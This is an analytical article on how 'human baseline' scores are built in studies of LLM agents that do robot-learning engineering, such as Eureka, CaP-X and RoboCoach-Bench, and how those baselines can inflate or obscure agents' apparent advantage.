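# Human baselines and LLM agents on robot-learning engineering tasks

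## Robot-learning engineering and the meanings of "human baseline"

In robot learning, a robot acquires a skill from data or practice instead of following motions a programmer worked out in advance. People still do most of the surrounding work. A robot-learning engineer sets up the task, decides what the robot may observe, writes the training code, and makes changes when the robot fails. Since 2023, researchers have given more and more of this job to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, and several studies report that a model matched or beat a "human" score.

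The term "human baseline" covers very different things. Sometimes the score comes from code published before the study began, and no person attempted the task for the comparison. When an agent scores higher than "human", readers therefore need to know what the human score measured.

### One task from start to finish

A robot-learning engineer produces a policy, the program or trained network that turns a robot's observations (camera images, joint angles) into actions. Classical robotics chains together separate modules for perception, planning and control. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Alibert and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open-source robot-learning library, explains that a learned policy instead maps observations directly to actions.

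Much of the development takes place in a simulator, a program that computes how a robot and the objects around it would move. Engineers can train a policy there over many thousands of attempts without breaking anything. *ManiSkill3* (2024) describes a simulator that runs most of its scenes in parallel on graphics processors and covers twelve categories of task, from table-top manipulation to walking humanoids.

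In one of ManiSkill's simpler tasks, a robot arm must stand a peg on end (*Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.lift_peg_upright*). The peg is 24 cm long and 5 cm thick. It starts flat on the table, at a random spot inside a 20 cm square, and the arm has 50 time steps to stand it up. Each attempt is called an episode.

The success rule is the test, usually yes or no, that decides whether an episode counts as a success. In the peg task, the peg must be within 0.08 radians (about 4.6 degrees) of vertical, and its centre must be within 5 mm of 12 cm above the table, the height it has when the peg stands on its end. ManiSkill's code would therefore fail a peg held 1 cm too high. The gripper doesn't have to let go of the peg, though a different ManiSkill task, placing a sphere in a container, does require release, according to the list of rules in *Self-Correcting VLA* (2026). Prose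 descriptions of the rule can mislead. *From Digital to Physical* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which includes the peg task in RoboCoach-Bench, a benchmark for LLM agents, describes the peg as "lifted to the target height", which sounds like a peg in the air.

Next the engineer has to choose how the policy will learn. In reinforcement learning, it learns by trial and error. After every action the program returns a number, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more of it. The algorithm looks for the policy that maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor, normally a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The engineer influences the policy's behaviour largely by choosing how the reward is calculated.

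The obvious choice is a reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else. But a policy that starts out moving at random will almost never stand a peg on end, so it would have nothing to learn from. Engineers therefore write "dense" rewards, which pay for partial progress. The one that ships with the peg task is

reward = |cos θ| + (1 − tanh 5d) + (1 − tanh 5g)/5

where θ is the angle between the peg and the vertical, d is how far the peg's centre is from the correct height, and g is the distance from the gripper to the peg, both in metres. Once the gripper holds the peg, the last term takes its full value of 0.2. When the success rule is met, the code replaces the whole sum with 3.

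A few reward values show why this work takes skill. The height term gives about 0.56 per step for an untouched peg. Holding the peg perfectly upright 1 cm above the table earns 2.15 out of 3 per step, but the episode still fails. Because a policy can collect a lot of reward without ever succeeding, studies in this area generally judge it by its success rate, the share of evaluation episodes that meet the success rule.

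In imitation learning, the policy needs no reward and instead learns to reproduce recorded demonstrations. People usually make these by teleoperation, steering the robot with a remote control, a second arm or a virtual-reality headset. Cadene and colleagues say that one popular small network can learn from as few as 50 recorded motions, though the engineer must retrain it whenever the conditions change. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a larger network that turns camera images and a written instruction into actions, so one network can serve many tasks. Engineers typically train an existing VLA further on demonstrations of the new task. The peg task can be learned from a reward or from demonstrations, since its task card in ManiSkill's *Table-Top 2 Finger Gripper Tasks* lists a dense reward, a sparse reward and a set of demonstrations.

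Then the engineer starts a training run, waits, and looks at the results. Lei and colleagues sort this evidence into three kinds. Error messages show where code fails to run, and training curves show when a policy has stopped learning or never began. Videos of the robot show failures that the other two don't, such as a jerky approach that knocks the object aside even though the curves look good.

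Suppose the videos show the arm keeping the peg upright just above the table. Being 1 cm too high lowers the reward by only 0.05 per step, so training does little to bring the peg down until the policy happens upon the jump to 3. The engineer might make the height term steeper, say by changing the 5 to 50, so that the same error lowers the reward by 0.46. But the term is now practically zero for a peg lying on the table or raised by a centimetre or two, so the new reward gives no guidance at the start of the lift. The engineer may try a mixture of the two terms, or drop the idea and collect demonstrations. Every attempt requires another training run. Lei and colleagues identify this cycle of writing, training, inspecting, revising and deciding whether to carry on as the bottleneck in routine research, more than any single missing component.

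Finally, the engineer evaluates the policy by freezing it, running it on fresh episodes and counting the successes. The result is more convincing when the developer has never seen the test conditions. For this reason, *RLE-Bench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a set of engineering tests for coding agents, keeps the evaluation seeds and reference material out of the agent's reach.

On a physical robot the cycle is the same but slower, because somebody has to put the peg back after each attempt and judge whether it worked. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie et al., 2026) identifies these two chores, reset and verification, as what has kept coding agents out of the laboratory, and has agents write code for both with some human guidance. The job also extends beyond policies. RLE-Bench includes tests of estimating where a half-hidden object lies and of designing a mobile base that will not tip over, on the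 grounds that software cannot make up for an underpowered machine.

### Agents, harnesses and trials

In these studies, an agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It edits code, runs it, reads the result and tries again. Lei and colleagues give their agent a terminal, a file editor and a task tracker. It also receives a written specification with the objective, the limits on time and computing power, the files it may change, some guidance on the task and the acceptance criteria. The agent has no direct access to the robot's sensors or motors and can affect the robot only by changing code.

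The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and feedback. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) starts from the broad formula "Agent = Model + Harness". Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses the word only for the layer that calls the model, handles its tool calls and decides when to stop, and counts instructions and tools as part of the "scaffold". The broad sense is more useful for interpreting results, because the same model can do well in one harness and badly in another, so a score reflects both the model and the harness.

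A trial is different from an episode. The AI company Anthropic defines a trial as one attempt at a task by an agent. For an engineering agent, a trial is the entire development run, which may take many hours and ends with a policy. An episode is one attempt by that policy to stand up the peg. A hundred episodes can show fairly well how one policy performs, but not whether the agent would produce an equally good policy if it started again.

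### Robot performance and engineering skill

A robot's performance differs from the skill of whoever built the system that makes it perform, but a success rate can seem to measure both.

Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a survey of robots that learn from their own experience, have a notation that keeps the two apart. They write x for the learner, meaning the policy and whatever else the robot has retained, and φ for the improver, meaning the procedures that select experience, construct feedback and update the learner. One round of learning is then

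xₜ₊₁ = U(xₜ, Dₜ), with φ determining the update U

where Dₜ is the experience available in round t. Robot performance is a property of x. Engineering skill shows in φ, in how much better x becomes for a given amount of data, time and computing power.

A person can take the place of either the policy or the improver. Someone who steers the arm by remote control and stands the peg up in 19 of 20 attempts takes the place of the policy. Her score is a baseline only for robot performance, because she has not written a reward or diagnosed a training run. A policy that beats her score is better at the task than she is with that equipment. An engineer who builds a policy takes the place of the improver, and may be bad at steering the arm by remote control.

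The same distinction applies to agents. In some RLE-Bench tasks, the agent operates a simulated robot itself, and a human teleoperator would be a sensible baseline. When the agent produces a trained policy, the right baseline is a person who also had to produce one. Even then, the policy's success rate is indirect evidence of the developer's skill, because it also depends on the starting code, the demonstrations and the hours of training, so a fair comparison has to hold those equal. Ma and colleagues make a related objection to most existing robotics benchmarks, which grade finished policies and controllers and so provide little information about whoever developed them.

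### What the "human" number can be

The studies that compare agents with humans, or might be expected to, use six kinds of reference point. The table shows what each would look like for the peg.

| Human reference | On the peg task | What a higher score would mean |
|---|---|---|
| A component written by an expert | ManiSkill's reward function, with the training algorithm held fixed | The agent wrote a better version of that one component |
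| Default code shipped with a platform | The success rate after somebody runs the published training code as it stands | The agent improved on the published set-up, however well or badly that suited the task |
| A method in which people help during training | A person takes the controls whenever the arm is about to knock the peg away | The agent's method worked better or faster than a method that relies on human help |
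| A score tied to hours of expert work | A success rate that should take a specialist, say, eight hours to reach | The agent did work worth about that many hours, if the estimate is sound |
| People tested for the study | Engineers attempt the task, and their policies go through the same evaluation | The agent outperformed those people under those conditions |
| None | Agents compete with each other or against a maximum score | Nothing about people |

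Researchers observe people doing the agent's job under known conditions only when they test people on it. An expert-written component is real human engineering, but comparing an agent's work with it leaves out the rest of an engineer's work, including deciding to work on that component.

Default code is the easiest reference to misread because tables of results may label it simply "human". Lei and colleagues use this label and explain that they obtained the figure by training policies with the original codebases. They call it an expert baseline because specialists wrote the code and a community of users has typically refined it, but they warn against treating it as an upper limit on what people can do. The label "human" doesn't distinguish a script that a platform's developers tuned for months from one they included to show that the task runs.

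In human-assisted training, a person is part of the method. Cadene and colleagues describe the general form, in which an operator makes targeted interventions during reinforcement learning. Xiao and colleagues compare their agents with what they call a "frontier human-in-the-loop method". People may contribute to both sides of such a comparison. In Xiao and colleagues' study, human feedback shaped the reset and verification code before the agents took over. The relevant comparison is then how much human effort each side used, and at what stage.

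## Eureka and CaP-X: agents against rewards and programs written by experts

The amount of human work behind a score matters just as much when the agent gets no help. Eureka compares a model's reward functions with ones that experts wrote by hand, and CaP-X does the same for robot control programs. Eureka's rewards matched or beat most of the human ones, whereas in CaP-X's main test the best models trailed the human programs by 56 percentage points. Eureka tried up to 400 rewards per task but left the human reward unrevised. In CaP-X, the human programmers debugged their programs for hours or weeks, while the model had one attempt.

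### How Eureka searches for a reward

Eureka automates the job that caused the trouble in the peg example, rewriting a reward until the policy learns the task. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 for the writing and ran the following loop:

1. GPT-4 receives a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's source code that shows what the robot can observe. The code it sees contains no reward.
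2. It writes 16 candidate reward functions. Some crash, but on every task at least one of the first 16 ran.
3. The system trains a policy on each working candidate by reinforcement learning and scores it with the task's own measure, such as distance run or whether a door ended up open.
4. It keeps the best candidate and compiles a "reward reflection", a text report of how the task score and each term of the reward changed during training.
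5. GPT-4 reads the report and writes 16 modified versions of the best reward, which go back to step 3.

Eureka ran five separate searches per task, each with five rounds of 16 candidates, for a total of 400 candidates. Each search took less than a day on a machine with eight data-centre graphics processors.

In one search, a simulated hand had to turn an object to a target orientation repeatedly, and the score was the number of consecutive successes. GPT-4's first reward function rewarded only alignment with the target, and the resulting policy scored 9.29. After reading the training report, GPT-4 added what it described as a penalty on large rotation speeds, and the next policy scored 10.43. But the code penalizes a speed ω above 5 by exp(−10(ω − 5)), which falls from 1 at the threshold to below 0.01 at ω = 5.5, so an object spinning much faster than the threshold gets almost no penalty.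 Eureka selects rewards by the score after training, so it can keep a term even when the reasoning behind it is wrong. It also trained each candidate only once during the search, so some of the gain may be luck.

Revising rewards helped more than writing more first attempts. The best of 32 rewards that GPT-4 wrote without revision did worse than the best reward after two rounds of 16. Cutting the report down to the task score alone lowered the average result by 28.6% on the nine tasks tested. On average, Eureka's rewards were worse than the human ones in the first round and overtook them only later in the search.

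### What the 83% and the 52% measure

The comparison covered 29 simulated tasks and 10 kinds of robot. Nine tasks came with the simulator, Isaac Gym, and included balancing a pole, opening a cabinet and making a humanoid run. The other 20 came from a benchmark for a pair of robot hands, and included throwing and catching objects, opening doors and unscrewing a bottle cap. According to the summary of results, Eureka outperformed human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%.

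The 83% includes ties. In the detailed results, Eureka's rewards matched or beat the human ones on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks, which is 24 of 29, or 83%.

The 52% rests on the human-normalised score, which puts tasks with different units on one scale:

human-normalised score = (method − sparse) / |human − sparse|

Each term is the task score of a trained policy. The "method" policy was trained on Eureka's reward, the "human" policy on the human reward, and the "sparse" policy directly on the task's own measure, with no reward for partial progress. When the human reward beats the sparse one, a result of 0 means that Eureka's reward did no better than the sparse one, and 1 means that it matched the human reward.

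In a hypothetical example, a robot runs at 2 m/s when trained with the sparse reward, 6 m/s with the human reward and 8 m/s with Eureka's. The score is (8 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 1.5, a normalised improvement of 50%, although the robot runs only a third faster than with the human reward.

The human-normalised score exaggerates gains when the human reward adds little to the sparse one. One of Eureka's rewards for the cabinet task has a normalised score of 11.98. The task score is a share between 0 and 1, so the numerator of the normalised score can't exceed 1. The human and sparse policies must therefore have scored within about 8 percentage points of each other, and the 11.98 is mostly due to that small gap.

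Ma, Liang and colleagues dealt with such outliers by limiting each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging, with the human reward scoring 1. That was sensible, but the average can still depend on a minority of tasks. An average improvement of 52% over 29 tasks totals about 15 points above human level, and a task at the upper limit contributes 2. Eight such tasks would be enough to produce the whole improvement, even if Eureka only equalled the human reward on the other 21.

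### Who wrote the human rewards

The human rewards came with the benchmarks. Reinforcement-learning researchers wrote them for tasks they had designed themselves, so the label "expert" is fair. But they wrote the rewards to make the benchmarks usable and weren't asked to maximize the score within a fixed number of attempts. The Eureka study doesn't report how long they spent.

The test favoured the human rewards in one respect, because developers had tuned each task's training settings to suit them and Eureka left those settings unchanged. Eureka also had an advantage, since it chose among its 400 candidates using the same measure that decided the comparison. Each final reward got five new training runs, which limits the benefit of a single lucky run.

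The published rewards were probably not the best their designers could do. Eureka cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% called their own rewards sub-optimal. On one of the two-handed tasks, holding a kettle and a bucket and pouring from one into the other, the published reward led to a success rate of 11%.

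The kettle task also appears in an experiment where the search started from the human reward instead of GPT-4's first attempt. The human reward always included a term for keeping the fingers near the handles, but it added the term for bringing the spout to the bucket only once both hands were close enough. The training report showed the spout term stuck near zero. After one round of revision, the success rate was 91%. On every task in this experiment, starting from the human reward worked better than either the human reward or Eureka alone. The Eureka paper suggests that human designers generally know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them into a reward. That may be right, but a person who read the same report might have fixed the kettle reward too. The comparison doesn't show whether GPT-4 was better at using the report or was just the only one to get it.

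Designers also want qualities that a task score doesn't capture. In another experiment, a person typed comments on how a simulated humanoid ran, and GPT-4 revised the reward in response. The resulting humanoid ran slightly slower than the one from the automatic search, but when twenty students not involved in the research watched videos of both, a large majority preferred the slower, steadier gait. A human-written reward that sacrifices some speed for stability would score lower on Eureka's measure.

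### DrEureka and later work on rewards

Eureka's policies ran only in simulation. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2024) extended the method to physical robots with two additions. The prompt instructed GPT-4 to include safety terms in the reward, such as smooth and stable movement. GPT-4 also chose the domain randomisation, the ranges over which the simulator varies friction, mass and other physical properties during training so that the policy can cope with a real robot. To keep these ranges realistic, the system first changed one property at a time and recorded the values at which an initial policy still worked.

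On a four-legged robot with a target speed of 2 m/s, the human-designed configuration reached 1.32 m/s. DrEureka's 16 configurations averaged 1.66 m/s, and the best reached 1.83 m/s. The policy from plain Eureka didn't walk. With DrEureka's reward but the human-designed physics ranges, the robot reached 1.35 m/s, almost the same as with the all-human configuration. Nearly all of DrEureka's advantage therefore depended on its choice of ranges rather than its reward.

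The designers of the human baseline had trained a single policy to follow commands at many speeds, but the study tested it at only one. DrEureka's top result also came from the best of 16 configurations that the team had tried on the robot. The team say they used the human design to test whether their method was useful on a task that researchers had already spent time on, and that the ranking matters less.

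Newer work has improved the search while keeping the same kind of human baseline. Eureka always builds on the latest best reward, whereas *RF-Agent* (2026) uses Monte Carlo tree search, which keeps several lines of revision open and selects which to pursue next. The human baselines in *RDA* (2026), which describes a "reward design agent", are the dense rewards that come with ManiSkill and with HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for humanoid robots. They include the one for the peg task, which gives a large reward for holding the peg too high.

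### Programs that control a robot directly

*CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that write a larger component, the whole policy. In this approach, called code as policy, the model writes a Python program that calls functions for perception and movement, and the robot acts as the program runs. The main tests involve no training.

The difficulty depends on which functions the program can call. With high-level ones, a program to lift a red cube needs only a few lines to find a grasp for "red cube", move the gripper there, close it, and raise it. With low-level functions, the program must find the cube's pixels in the camera image, combine them with depth readings to get points in space, plan a grasp, convert it from the camera's coordinates to the robot's, and work out the joint angles that put the gripper there. A mistake in the coordinate conversion can make the gripper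 miss the cube.

CaP-Bench, the benchmark within CaP-X, uses seven simulated tasks: lifting a cube, stacking cubes, restacking them, wiping up a spill, inserting a peg, lifting an object with two arms, and passing an object from one arm to the other. Fu and colleagues count 12 models but list 13, ranging from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 to an open Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Each model had 100 trials per task at each level where it was tested.

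| Level | Functions | Information for the model |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | High-level | Exact object positions from the simulator |
| S2 | High-level | Object positions estimated from camera images |
| S3 | Low-level | Camera-based perception, with examples of how to use the functions |
| S4 | Low-level | Camera-based perception, with descriptions of the functions but no examples |
| M1 | High-level | As S2, plus printed output and error messages after each program |
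| M2 | High-level | As M1, plus a new camera image |
| M3 | High-level | As M1, plus a written description of what changed in the scene |
| M4 | Low-level | As S3, plus the feedback of M3 |

At the single-turn S levels, the model writes one program and gets no feedback from running it. At the multi-turn M levels, it can write another program after seeing what the last one did. The simulator doesn't reset between programs, so the model must deal with any problems its earlier programs caused.

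Average success rose at every step from S4 up to S1. At S4, the best models solved a little over 30% of trials, and the CaP-X project page, *LMs Can Zero-Shot on Robotics Tasks*, reports a gap of 56 percentage points between them and the human programs. Better functions narrow the gap, partly because fewer programs crash, but don't necessarily close it. Weaker models gain the most. At S2, the small Qwen model succeeded in 25% of cube lifts, 4% of cube stacks and 30% of wipes, compared with 93%, 73% and 100% for the human programs. Fu and colleagues then trained the model on those three tasks by reinforcement learning, which raised its success rates to 80%, 44% and 93%.

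When a model does well at S1, part of its score is due to the work of whoever wrote the high-level functions, so Fu and colleagues recommend judging coding agents mainly by how well they do with the low-level ones.

Most models also did better with printed output and error messages as feedback (M1) than with a single attempt. When raw camera images were added (M2), they did worse than with text feedback alone. Replacing the images with a written description (M3) gave the best results. With M3 feedback, Gemini 3 Pro did better using low-level functions than it had in a single attempt using high-level ones.

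### How the expert programs were made

Seven of the paper's authors, each with at least two years of robotics programming experience, wrote the human programs. For each task and level, one of them wrote a script using the same functions as the models, then ran it, read the output and fixed bugs until the script was reliable. Lifting and stacking cubes took a few hours. Peg insertion and the two-arm handover took two to three weeks each. The finished scripts averaged 88.5% on the single-turn levels.

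The human programmers could run and debug their code, but at levels S1 to S4 the model couldn't. Each human script is also one finished program that runs in many episodes, while the model writes a new program in every trial, so its score is an average over a hundred first drafts. The data therefore support the claim that the models' first drafts were much less reliable than debugged programs by experienced engineers. Fu and colleagues make a broader claim, presenting the gap in their main chart as evidence that models still trail people in writing robot-control code. We don't know how the engineers' own first drafts would have scored, but even the easy tasks took them several rounds of trial and error.

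Fu and colleagues describe the human result as close to the upper limit for fixed, hand-written code. That's plausible on their seven main tasks, but less so on two extra tasks from BEHAVIOR, a simulator of household activities, where a wheeled humanoid has to find an object and pick it up. The human program picked up a soda can in 72% of episodes but a radio in only 36%. It often failed with the radio because the robot drove too close and lost sight of it.

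### What CaP-Agent0 recovered

Fu and colleagues built CaP-Agent0, a harness, to close the gap without training a model. It works with low-level functions only and adds three things. After each turn, a vision model describes in words what has changed. The coding model can call a library of nine helper functions. The system also requests nine drafts per turn, either all from one model or three each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and another model call merges them into one program.

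With these additions, CaP-Agent0 roughly matched or outperformed the human programs on four of the seven tasks. On the radio task, it succeeded in 56% of episodes, compared with 36% for the human program. On the soda can task, both succeeded in 72%. The human program failed when the radio went out of view, while the agent moved the robot to get a better view.

This reverses the earlier asymmetry, because CaP-Agent0 can watch an attempt go wrong and write new code before it ends, whereas the human script has to run as written. Fu and colleagues state that they meant to compare fixed code, however well debugged, with an agent that can recover during an attempt. That comparison is useful for anyone choosing how to run a robot, but it doesn't show that the agent programs as well as the engineers, who couldn't step in during the scored attempts.

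Fu and colleagues built the helper library from successful programs that all their models had written for the same seven tasks, so CaP-Agent0 started with solutions to parts of the test. *SEAR* (2026) points out this overlap in a survey of similar systems, and adds that the experiment on the library's value had no matched restarts, a control that puts the same effort into fresh attempts. Without that control, it's hard to say how much the library itself contributed.

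The radio result also looks fragile. Each BEHAVIOR figure comes from 25 trials, so 56% against 36% is 14 successes against 9. *MobiAgent* (2026), which presents a competing system, also tested CaP-X on the radio task, and the robot reached the radio in all 10 trials but grasped it in only 2. That test was small and used different scenes, but a lead of five successes still needs stronger evidence.

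### Newer models on the same kinds of task

The strongest models in CaP-X date from late 2025. Results for newer ones cover parts of the same task collections, under different rules.

The largest change is on LIBERO-PRO, a set of table-top tasks that moves objects or alters the instruction to catch policies that have memorised a scene. CaP-Agent0 averaged 18% on 30 of these tasks. Fan, He and colleagues (2026) report in *CaPtain* that GPT-6 Astra with a coding harness now solves 94.0% of LIBERO-PRO episodes. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write robot-control code, which reached 78.5%. The harnesses and test protocols differ, but several other recent agents score above 70%, so differences in protocol are unlikely to explain most of the rise.

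Fan and colleagues report that their small model scores 75.0 on CaP-Bench, higher than the frontier models they compare it with. But the small model can make up to 60 requests per episode and receives the result of each, so its setup is closer to CaP-Agent0's than to the one-shot condition.

*Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in all 5 episodes from Robosuite (the simulator behind CaP-Bench's seven tasks), 8 of 10 from LIBERO-PRO and none of 5 from BEHAVIOR. These samples are too small to show much more than that BEHAVIOR's household tasks remain hard. *CodeActionBench* (2026) gave each model three attempts at each of 25 other manipulation tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 73.3% of attempts and Claude Opus 5 in 49.3%. In a different harness, Opus 5 had almost the same success rate, 45.3%, but solved only 14 tasks at least once,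 compared with 19 in the first harness.

*ACE-CaP-0* (2026) comes closest to the way CaP-X's human programmers worked. Its coding agent develops a program by running it on a physical robot, sometimes tests it in simulation, and can ask a person for a demonstration. The program is then frozen, and neither the agent nor a person can intervene during the test. Over eight tasks with 30 episodes each, the frozen programs succeeded in 221 of 240 episodes (92.1%). This rate isn't directly comparable to the experts' 88.5%, because the tasks are different and people supplied demonstrations. But it does show that a model can write fixed programs that work reliably on real robots when it has time to debug, which CaP-X's one-shot levels didn't allow.

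### The engineering that neither study hands over

In Eureka, GPT-4 started with a working simulator, a list of observations, a task score and a training algorithm whose settings other people had tuned. CaP-X's models started with working perception and movement functions and a success rule. Some of this was hard to produce. CaP-X's experts spent two to three weeks on peg insertion or the handover, partly on finding the right functions and comparing alternatives, and the models started with the results of that work.

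If a reward keeps failing, the cause may be what the robot can observe or the training settings, but Eureka could only write another reward. Fu and colleagues note that programs remain brittle at insertion and pouring, where the robot must adjust continuously to contact, and suggest using a trained policy for such movements. An engineer stuck on peg insertion could switch to one, but a model in CaP-Bench had to keep writing programs. A win in either study therefore covers one component of a system whose other parts were already chosen. RoboCoach-Bench, the benchmark from Lei and colleagues, removes much of that restriction by giving the agent the whole training pipeline.

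## Where the advantage in RoboCoach-Bench comes from

In RoboCoach-Bench, agents built on seven language models develop policies for 32 robot-learning tasks, each of which has a "human" success rate for comparison. The agents work in a harness called RoboCoach, which shows them error messages, training curves and videos of the robot, and can send them back to an earlier version of their code or have them start over. The agents beat the human rate by 13, 20 or 27 percentage points, depending on which average is used. About half of the 27 points comes from six entries in one simulator, ManiSkill, where the platform's own code did badly and a model's first draft usually did well. Lei and colleagues publish a score for every task but not this breakdown, so the group averages and shares below are new calculations from their tables.

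### Where the "human" scores come from

No engineer attempted these tasks for the study. For standing a peg on end, for example, the "human" success rate is 12%, and it came from running ManiSkill's published code.

In the 21 "improving" tasks, the agent starts from working code of this kind. In the other 11, called "from scratch", it gets a template with the central parts left blank. The first version of the paper, titled *EmboCoach-Bench*, describes the supplied code as "functional but sub-optimal" and says it gives a non-trivial initial performance in the improving tasks. But on peg insertion, where the arm slides a peg into a hole in the side of a box, the reference score is 0%.

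In the paper's appendix, Lei and colleagues attribute the 12% on the peg task to the complexity of reward design, and suggest that agents can explore rewards "that lie beyond human intuition". But running a script can't show the limits of human intuition. An engineer who saw 12% would start revising, and the reference doesn't include those revisions.

Lei and colleagues also don't say how long the simulated reference policies trained, whereas the agents had fixed limits, such as four hours of training for a task in which two arms put an object in a cabinet. Training time can decide the result in reinforcement learning, because a policy that fails after a short run may succeed after a longer one. The study also includes a few tests on physical robots, and in one set of these, the agent and the human engineers started from the same VLA and trained for nine hours on eight graphics processors.

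Even with equal training time, a higher score wouldn't show what the agent had improved. For the task of pushing a cube to a target, the agent could edit the reward file and the training script, so a gain could come from a better reward, better training settings or both.

### How the ManiSkill references compare with published results

If the references were typical of what the published code can do, other researchers' results should look similar. The platform's own pages don't allow an exact check, because ManiSkill's *Baselines* links to training curves but has no table of scores. The curves in *On Policy RL Results* come from developer-tuned runs of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They cover the peg task, peg insertion and pulling a cube, and the horizontal axis extends to 80 million simulation steps.

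*Video2STL* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026) gives the closest numerical comparison. It used PPO with ManiSkill's own dense rewards as a baseline on four tasks: pushing a cube, standing up a peg, stacking cubes and placing a sphere. Training ran for 2 million steps on the pushing task and 25 million on the peg task. On average, the policies met the success rule at some point in 81.5% of episodes and still met it at the end in 59.5%.

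Those averages imply a minimum average success rate for pushing and peg-standing, the two tasks that also appear in RoboCoach-Bench. Four tasks averaging 81.5% have a total of 326, so even if the stacking and sphere policies never failed, the other two would have to total 126, an average of 63%. The RoboCoach-Bench references for those two are 51% and 12%, an average of about 32%. If both studies count success at any point, ManiSkill's rewards can produce at least twice the references' average success rate. If RoboCoach-Bench counts only success at the end, the minimum drops to 19% and the two sets of results are compatible.

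Other evidence suggests that the references are low. According to *Gaze on the Prize* (2025), PPO can solve the pushing, pulling and peg-standing tasks in reasonable training time even when the policy receives only images from a single camera. That is hard to reconcile with references of 51%, 43% and 12%, although "solvable" doesn't specify a success rate and the training settings may differ.

The 92% reference for picking up a cube looks much more normal. Tao (2024), in *rl robotics speedrun*, got PPO to at least 95% on that task after about 80 seconds of training. Weak references therefore affect particular tasks, not everything that ships with ManiSkill.

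Peg insertion is different again, because the unmodified code's 0% has a precedent. *HACMan++* (2024) notes that the original ManiSkill paper also reported no successes, and its own experiments use an easier version with a fixed hole and a slightly looser fit. In *R3D* (2026), four existing imitation-learning methods completed the insertion in 0% to 2% of attempts on the older ManiSkill2, although most of them usually grasped the peg. Both sets of results come from older simulators, and the second also comes from learning from demonstrations, so neither is directly comparable. But they make the unmodified code's zero believable. The best agent reached 94% on peg insertion, which is therefore more impressive than the top score of 100% on the peg task.

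The reference and agent scores may also come from different numbers of test episodes. Lei and colleagues describe every score as a fraction of 100 episodes. But the agents' ManiSkill scores are all rounded multiples of 1/16, such as 6%, 31%, 62% and 94%, as 16 episodes would produce. Sixteen episodes can't produce the reference scores of 43%, 51%, 73% and 92%.

### The imitation-learning references look stronger

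Seven tasks use imitation learning. Four come from RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots, and three from Robomimic, a benchmark for learning from human demonstrations. A published score is comparable with the reference scores for these tasks only if the policy learned from the same demonstrations, received the same observations and trained for as long. The cabinet task, for example, supplies 1,000 demonstrations, so the score of a policy trained on 50 would be a poor comparison for the task's 36% reference score.

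Lei and colleagues also had each model write its code once, with no feedback from running it. These one-shot rewrites of the supplied code are another way to judge a reference. If almost any rewrite beats the original code by a wide margin, the original probably had an obvious weakness. On RoboTwin, the rewrites scored close to the reference. On the cabinet task they scored between 33% and 40%, and the reference is 36%. On a task where the robot places a phone on a stand, they scored between 23% and 31%, and the reference is 27%.

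The gains on RoboTwin came from feedback and a search over alternatives. Without either, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 47% on the four tasks, just below the reference average of 49%. With both, it reached 61%. The agent had the advantage of repeated training runs, which the reference did not, but to improve it still had to find changes it had missed on its first attempt.

A gain over the reference can be a poor guide to a policy's quality. On Robomimic's tool-hanging task, the best agents' policies succeeded only 8% of the time, compared with 2% for the reference.

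The benchmark includes the task of fitting a square nut over a peg twice, once with imitation learning, where the reference score is 68%, and once with reinforcement learning, where it is 12%. The best agent raised the reinforcement-learning score to 48%. The benchmark counts this as a 36-point win over "human", although the unmodified imitation-learning code still scores 20 points higher. An engineer who was free to choose the method would probably have switched to imitation learning, but the benchmark fixes the method in advance.

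### Three averages and the 26.5% claim

The reference averages 60.2% over the 32 tasks. The seven models average 73.0%, which is 12.8 points higher and the smallest of the three leads. This is the best estimate of what somebody would get by picking one of the seven at random.

Gemini 3.0 Pro had the highest average of any single model, 80.2%, a lead of 20.0 points. Six of the seven models finished above the reference average. The exception was Qwen3 Coder-Plus, at 53.3%.

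The best-model-per-task average uses the highest score from any agent on each task. It comes to 87.6%, a lead of 27.4 points, but no single agent scored that high. To get this result in practice, a laboratory would have to run all seven agents on every task and keep the best policy each time. Choosing winners by their test scores also favours lucky runs.

The first version of RoboCoach-Bench claims in its abstract that agents surpass human-engineered baselines by 26.5% in average success rate. The abstract doesn't explain how this average was calculated, but it almost certainly uses the best model on each task. In that version's tables, the gain is 0.33 on the 21 improving tasks and 0.14 on the 11 from-scratch tasks. Weighting those rounded figures by the number of tasks gives 26.5 points, while the unrounded task scores give 26.7. The gain of the best single model, Gemini, is too small to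 match, at 19.5 points (81.3% against 61.8% for the reference).

The "26.5%" is also a difference in percentage points, equivalent to a relative increase of about 44% over the reference. Using percentage points therefore doesn't exaggerate the result, but the choice of average does if readers take it as one agent's performance.

### Which tasks supply the lead

The table groups the 32 entries. Meta-World is a collection of simulated tasks for a single robot arm. The two middle columns show the average gain over the reference, in percentage points.

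| Group | Entries | Average reference | Gain, best model per task | Gain, average of seven models | Share of the 27.4-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill: push-cube, peg insertion, and pull-cube and peg-standing in both settings | 6 | 27% | +72 | +69 | 49% |
| ManiSkill: pick-cube in both settings, push-T, poke-cube | 4 | 87% | +2 | −20 | 1% |
| Meta-World, reference below 100% | 7 | 51% | +44 | +12 | 35% |
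| Meta-World, reference at 100% | 7 | 100% | 0 | −11 | 0% |
| Imitation learning on RoboTwin and Robomimic | 7 | 50% | +13 | +6 | 10% |
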